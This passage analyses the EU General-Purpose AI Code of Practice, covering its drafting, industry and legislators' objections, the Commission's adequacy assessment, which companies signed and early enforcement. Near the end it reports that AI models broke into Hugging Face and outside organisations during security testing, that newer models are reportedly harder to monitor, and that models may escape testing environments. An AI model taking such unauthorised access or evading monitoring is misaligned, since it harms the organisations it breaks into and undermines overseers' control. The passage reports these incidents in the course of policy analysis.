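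The commitments on adopting a safety framework and identifying risks cite no provision, but one of the draft's general objectives links the whole safety section to Article 55(1) and Recital 114. This shows the section's purpose, but not which words of Article 55 support each commitment.

The AI Office was more specific in the Q&A that it updated alongside the third draft. The European Commission replied there that some duties concern the development phase "explicitly or implicitly", despite the Act's general exclusion of research and development. It cited the duties to notify it of large models, to assess risks from development, and to document training and testing. This properly answers CCIA's general objection because it identifies the provisions.

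The AI Office was less certain about the boundary between models and systems, a problem Microsoft and CCIA had raised. It said the Code should concern only the duties of model providers, but called it "an important question" which measures belonged at the model level and which at the system level.

### The argument that the text had changed

The drafters worked quickly and revised a great deal. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave participants two weeks to comment. When the second draft came out, the European Commission (2024) expected the third in the week of 17 February 2025. The third draft appeared on 11 March, about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so the drafters were still working on it when Google filed in Germany its two papers on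 the second draft.

By then the drafters had received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Commission later counted more than 1,600 in all. If that figure includes the opening consultation, the third draft drew at least 480, more than either earlier draft.

In the second draft, the chairs told participants that their feedback had led to "substantial changes", according to the European Commission. The number of commitments fell with each later version. The second draft had at least 21, since its commitment on publishing safety documents was number 21. The third draft, in March, had 18, of which 16 applied only to models with systemic risk, the European Commission announced. The final text has 12, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter, so the whole reduction after March came from the safety rules.

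The drafters gave up less than these figures suggest. Merging two commitments lowers the count without reducing anyone's work, and commitments can differ widely in how many measures they contain. Outside evaluation, for example, no longer has its own commitment but is still the default.

The count also does not show why the drafters removed a measure. They might have accepted that it had no basis in the Act, thought it useful but too expensive, or found that nobody could carry it out. A deletion therefore does not show that they thought the earlier draft went too far. Not every change favoured the companies, since several copyright measures became stricter.

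Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented industry's part in designing the Code as a reason to sign it. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews, 2025) quotes her as saying that the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Her remarks may have reassured companies about the burden, but a text that suits the companies using it can still go beyond the Act.

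Even after the cuts to the safety chapter, the law firm Paul, Weiss told providers to consider the risk of publicly accepting commitments that "may go beyond the text of the AI Act itself".

### The argument that signing is voluntary

The European Commission answered the question of whether the Code goes beyond the Act by writing that the Code "does not impose obligations". It added that the Code helps providers comply with the Act "without exceeding its scope".

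These are separate claims. The first would be true of any voluntary code, even one that asked signatories to publish all their source code. The second is about the contents of this Code, and only a comparison of its measures with the Act could establish it. The Commission did not make that comparison in its answer, and some of the measures, such as the one on complaints from rightsholders, contradict the second claim.

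Voluntary signing limits the harm an excessive measure can do. The European Commission says in its FAQ for signatories that it will invite them to sign any updated version, so a stricter text would not automatically bind existing signatories.

The Commission's reply also did not answer the question raised by firms that had not yet decided whether to sign. They knew they could refuse, but wanted to know whether getting the Code's benefits would require them to do things the legislators had never asked of them.

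### What the adequacy assessment tested

The Commission's formal opinion on the Code, C(2025) 5361, is dated 1 August 2025. Its central finding, according to CADE Project, is that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission noted that the twelve commitments address the documentation listed in Annex XI, incident reporting under Article 55(1)(c) and cybersecurity under Article 55(1)(d), among other duties. It also concluded that the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act.

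Article 56(6) required a check only of whether the Code covered the Act's duties, so an official could take each duty and look for something in the Code that deals with it. To find out whether the Code goes too far, the official would have to take each measure in the Code and look for a duty that requires it. The complaints procedure would stand out only in this second check.

Neither account of the opinion reports that the Commission carried out this second exercise. CADE Project comes closest, saying the Commission found that the Code "aligns with the legal framework", but a text can align with a law in its aims and structure while going beyond it in places. The Commission's statement that the Code did not exceed the Act's scope could not have come from the assessment either, because the Commission published that statement with the Code in July, before the assessment.

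Andrews reports that Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, said in July that his group would watch how the Commission and member states assessed whether the Code aligned with the Act's requirements.

The AI Board assessed the Code separately, as the opinion had said it would. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), states that both the Commission and the Board confirmed the Code as adequate. The Board's assessment adds the member states' judgement, but on the same question of coverage.

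#### The missing performance indicators

The Commission noticed that the Code lacked performance indicators, which the drafters had dropped in March. CADE Project reports that the Commission accepted the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, as adequate for now. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) adds that the Commission encouraged performance metrics in later versions.

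This part of the opinion weakens the industry's objection to sending the AI Office reports that Article 55 does not mention. If those reports replace the indicators that Article 56 provides for, they have a purpose under the Act. The companies had asked for fewer indicators, and without indicators the reports became harder to drop. This reasoning applies to reports on how a signatory has carried out a measure, but not to forecasts of the company's future models.

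#### The caveat on copyright

The Commission also emphasised that signing the Code does not replace a company's other obligations under EU law, particularly copyright law. The Copyright chapter contains the same caveat. This helps to answer the charge that the Code rewrites copyright law, because a rightsholder can still sue a signatory that has followed every measure, and the court will apply the directive. It also means that signatories get less in return for accepting commitments that in places exceed their duties under the AI Act, because those commitments do not protect them from an infringement claim.

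The Commission can reconsider its opinion on the Code's adequacy, and the AI Office is due to review the Code at least every two years. A review would be an opportunity to check each measure against the Act, although Article 56 does not require one.

### The negotiators who thought the Code asked too little

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft appeared, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to complain that the draft narrowed the Act. They included Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had led the negotiations for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The others were current and former members from the centre-right, liberal, green and social democratic groups. Fortune (2025) published the letter in full.

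The politicians mainly objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The draft listed some risks that every signatory had to assess and others for signatories to consider, and it put discrimination and threats to democratic processes on the second list. The politicians feared that a provider could adopt "more extreme political positions" or allow its model to interfere in elections and still comply with the Code. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not respect the Act. CCIA had used the word "undemocratic" three months earlier to describe additions to the law.

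The legal arguments were also alike. Martin Ebers had argued that only the legislators could add requirements to the Act. The politicians cited a 2012 judgment, Parliament v Council (C-355/10), in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they contained essential choices reserved for the legislature. If that principle stops a code from adding to the Act, it should also stop a code from removing something essential. Both arguments face the same difficulty, because the judgment concerned a binding Council decision and the Code is not binding.

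Civil society groups sent Virkkunen a similar complaint that month. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the third draft had moved child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent to the voluntary list. The groups said the Code risked "underserving" the Act's framework.

#### How strong the complaint was

The politicians could rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. Recital 110 also names disinformation, harmful bias and effects on democratic processes. A code that left these risks to the provider's discretion would be a poor guide to Article 55.

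The politicians passed too quickly over the definition's link to high-impact capabilities. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models fall under the extra rules with the question of which risks their providers must then assess, and that capabilities matter only for the first. But Article 3(65) mentions capabilities in the definition of systemic risk itself, so the drafters had good reason to ask whether a given risk depended on them, though less reason to assume that risks to democracy never do.

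The drafters had a partial defence in the third draft's preamble, which said that the absence of a specific measure did not release providers from their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still breach Article 55 by ignoring a serious risk to elections. This protection might be weak in practice. The Commission says in its FAQ that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so risks the Code omits are likely to get less attention.

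The final text partly met the complaint. Signatories must still assess the four specified risks. They must also list other risks that their model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide which of these are systemic, though they may conclude that none are.

#### The second protest, and the welcome a week later

On 9 July, the day before publication, members of Parliament from several parties protested again. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Andrews names Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak among them. They also asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament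 on the late changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. If that report was right, the companies that complained of overreach saw the final draft before the legislators did.

Article 55 contains no general duty to publish safety documents, so removing most of the commitment to publish them did not narrow the Act. On this point, the members were defending a commitment that went beyond the Act.

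A week later, Benifei and McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, endorsed the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they urged every provider to sign the Code and implement it in full. Benifei told Andrews's publication that the members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while providers had won "important concessions". Voss was less satisfied and said the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act.

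### Complaints from both sides

The two groups were mostly criticizing different measures, so criticism from both sides does not show that the Code was about right. It could go too far on outside evaluators and still do too little about discrimination. In that case, companies would have an unnecessary commitment and the public would lack a protection that the Act provides.

The two sides disagreed directly about publishing safety documents. On the list of compulsory risks, the companies wanted to remove harmful manipulation and the politicians wanted to add threats to democracy. Both had to argue from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which is broad enough to make either case plausible and doesn't list specific risks that would settle the question.

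The politicians had helped negotiate the Act, but courts interpret it by its adopted text, context and purpose, and give little weight to what individual negotiators say afterwards. The same caution applies to CCIA's account of what the legislators had rejected.

In their August assessment, the Commission and the Board found that the Code covered Articles 53 and 55. This meant rejecting the politicians' complaint that it left out duties in Article 55, an omission that would have made the Code inadequate. They did not have to decide whether the industry's complaint was correct.

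## Meta outside the Code and the companies that signed with reservations

A company that rejects the Code still has to meet its duties under the AI Act, and the Commission decides whether it has. If officials use the Code to judge such a company, measures that go beyond the Act can affect it even though it never accepted them. Meta, xAI and Google all criticised the Code, but in July 2025 Meta refused to sign it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Google signed all three.

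### Complying without signing

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to a code nor follows a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Article 53(4) covers the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A company can therefore use the Code for one set of duties and its own methods for the other.

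A company that uses its own methods instead of the Code may leave out any measure that Articles 53 and 55 do not require, but it has to describe what it does to meet each duty and why that is enough. A signatory can cite the Code, which the Commission has already found adequate.

On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the European Commission asks non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. They send these reports through EU SEND, which keeps them confidential. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests a comparison with the Code, called a gap analysis.

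Suppose a provider respects every opt-out but has no procedure for complaints from rightsholders. A gap analysis would list the missing procedure. The provider could correctly answer that Article 53(1)(c) does not require one, but it would be answering officials who say the Code adds nothing to the Act. An official who took that position literally would expect the provider to have an equivalent for every missing measure.

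### What signatories got in return

The Commission promised signatories "increased trust" as well as leniency in the first year, but its two descriptions of that leniency differ slightly. In the FAQ, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment. In its questions and answers on the final Code, it dropped that qualification and added that the AI Office would not reproach signatories that had not fully implemented the Code for violating the Act.

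Two lawyers at the firm William Fry saw this as a two-tier system that protected signatories and exposed everyone else to immediate legal risk, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The difference was probably smaller, because the Commission could not fine any provider, or formally demand information from one, until 2 August 2026. It might later try to fine a non-signatory for its conduct in the first year, but the company could object that the power to fine did not yet apply.

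Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to a request for information or for refusing access to a model, as *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these.

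When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether they count for or against the provider. A signatory that carried out every measure but still breached the Act could reasonably ask for a lower fine. If the signatory had ignored a measure, the Commission might reply that the provider knew what was expected. In either case, the Commission would first have to find a breach of the Act. A non-signatory has no Code commitments to cite, but it can still argue that its own precautions make a large fine disproportionate.

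### Three responses to the same text

| | Meta | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | None | Safety and Security | All three |
| Main objection when deciding | Legal uncertainty and measures far beyond the Act | Copyright rules are "over-reach"; other parts harm innovation | Departures from copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Own means of compliance | Own means of compliance | The Code |
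| Systemic-risk duties | Own means of compliance | The Code | The Code |

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025. In the statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it credited the Act and the Code with a part that promotes AI safety, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It did not name a particular measure.

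xAI's choice does not match the legal strength of the objections very well. By signing the Safety and Security chapter, it accepted outside evaluation as the default, although this is one of the clearest cases of the Code adding to the Act. By refusing the Copyright chapter, it avoided the complaints procedure and the promise to obey robots.txt on websites anywhere in the world. But Article 53 still requires xAI to have a copyright policy that identifies and respects opt-outs. It probably gained even less by refusing the Transparency chapter, because Annexes XI and XII already require most of the same documentation. It did avoid a few additions, such as the 14-day deadline for answering downstream companies.

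Google had announced a day earlier that it would sign. Agence Europe quotes Kent Walker as saying that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that parts of the Act and the Code could still slow the development of AI in Europe. These reservations did not change Google's commitments, because a signatory cannot opt out of individual measures.

Google gained some influence over how the Code works in practice. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Kroet reports in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* that Google said it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

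In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, as well as xAI. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Microsoft, although Microsoft had filed the fullest set of objections to the third draft. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Meta did sign a separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, PPC Land reported in July 2026. According to the same report, a company that does not sign that code may have to justify its methods to authorities in many member states. This advantage of signing matters less for Meta than for most companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office itself enforces the labelling rules if the same company provides both the model and the system built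 on it.

### Are signatories worse off?

CCIA argued on its Disruptive Competition Project blog that measures beyond the Act would disadvantage signatories relative to non-signatories and so undermine the Code's purpose. It was writing about the third draft, but the reasoning applies to any added duty in the final text. For example, if two developers test their models equally well with their own staff, and both fully comply with Article 55, only the signatory also has to look for outside evaluators.

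The Commission warns in its FAQ that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life because, it says, the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is a fair reason to ask more questions, but for a company they are also a burden that comes with using a freedom the Act gives it.

Both claims can be true, because signatories have to carry out extra measures and non-signatories have to explain their own methods. Which is the greater burden depends on the company. A developer that already uses outside testers and answers rightsholders' complaints gives up little by signing, while one that relies on its own testers and trains outside the EU gives up more. A company of Meta's size can also afford the lawyers and engineers to defend its own methods, which a small provider may not be able to do.

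The number of signatories is evidence against CCIA's conclusion, at least for the final text. Google and Microsoft knew the objections in detail and still signed. They may have thought the benefits outweighed the extra measures, or wanted to avoid a public conflict with the Commission.

The claim that non-signatories are measured against the Code anyway is partly right. The gap analysis makes the Code the natural starting point, and a shortage of staff could increase its influence, because officials with little time will find it easier to compare a company with an existing list than to assess its methods from first principles. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

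A measure from the Code could become binding on a company that rejected it. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. It may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. If Meta settled a case by offering to use outside evaluators, the Commission could hold it to that promise, even though Article 55 contains no general duty to use them. This would require both a concern about a specific systemic risk and an offer from Meta, so refusing the Code would not be enough to trigger it.

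### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

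The Commission's list had only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients must have been outside the Code. This is weak evidence that the Commission singled out non-signatories, because many other companies probably supply general-purpose models without having signed.

Officials gave a different reason for their choice of providers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission left some providers out of the safety questions because it had already been in close contact with them. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

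This matches the approach the AI Office had announced. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls informal talks about compliance "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Signatories are likely to be in closer contact with the AI Office because they already send it their safety frameworks and model reports. But a company outside the Code could also avoid some formal questions by cooperating.

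#### Whether the questions follow the Code

The full list of questions is not public. Cornelißen quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, describing two sets of questions, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. These are the subjects of the Code's three chapters, but Articles 53 and 55 divide the duties in the same way. The Code does not cover training summaries, so the questions about those cannot come from it.

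The subjects that Virkkunen mentioned to Euractiv are more informative:

- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Theft falls under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, and monitoring is a natural part of assessing the risks of a model's use. Access for outside evaluators is in the Code but not in Article 55. So evaluator access, the measure the industry had opposed most consistently, was among the first subjects of enforcement.

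Asking who carried out a company's evaluations does not exceed the Act, because officials cannot judge the evaluations without knowing this. The Commission has not published a decision showing how it would treat a company that relies only on its own testers.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires non-signatories to comply with its own articles, not the Code's chapters. The phrase is Mätzler's, and he may have meant it as shorthand. If it accurately describes officials' view, they are already using the Code to judge companies that rejected it.

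Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request first.

### Questions for two full signatories

The closest publicly known scrutiny has been of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. During security testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

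According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Signing the Code therefore did not protect either company from formal questions after an incident. The Commission's promise of more trust for signatories did not extend to overlooking incidents. The two cases also don't show that signatories get more scrutiny than others, since the incidents would explain the questions.

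They do make CCIA's objection to the third draft's requirements for the development phase more practical. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission's guidelines apply the Act's duties from the start of training. If a court disagreed, a non-signatory could answer that the Act did not apply to its tests. A signatory could make the same argument against a fine, but it would still have to explain whether it had kept its promises about safety during development. CCIA would then be right that the signatory was worse off.

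Some campaigners want the Commission to treat those promises more like law. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce both the Act and the Code fully, including by imposing fines and removing models from the market.

### Meta since August 2026

It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request for information. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. The Commission might well have had questions for Meta, because Borak names Meta's models, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in connection with the year's hacking incidents.

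Meta has also not publicly explained how it meets the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may have sent the AI Office the report that the Commission asks of non-signatories, but that report would not be public. Meta has until August 2027 to bring any models it had on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, so an explanation would for now mainly concern newer models.

Meta has not announced any change in its position on the Code. In May 2026, Christoph thought Meta might have a reason to join if the AI Office made things visibly harder for non-signatories. There is no public sign so far that it has. The Commission has not announced a fine or an order against any provider under these rules, and the companies known to have received questions are signatories.

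No court case testing the Code's legality has become public either. The most likely test is still an appeal by a fined company, which could be years away. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.
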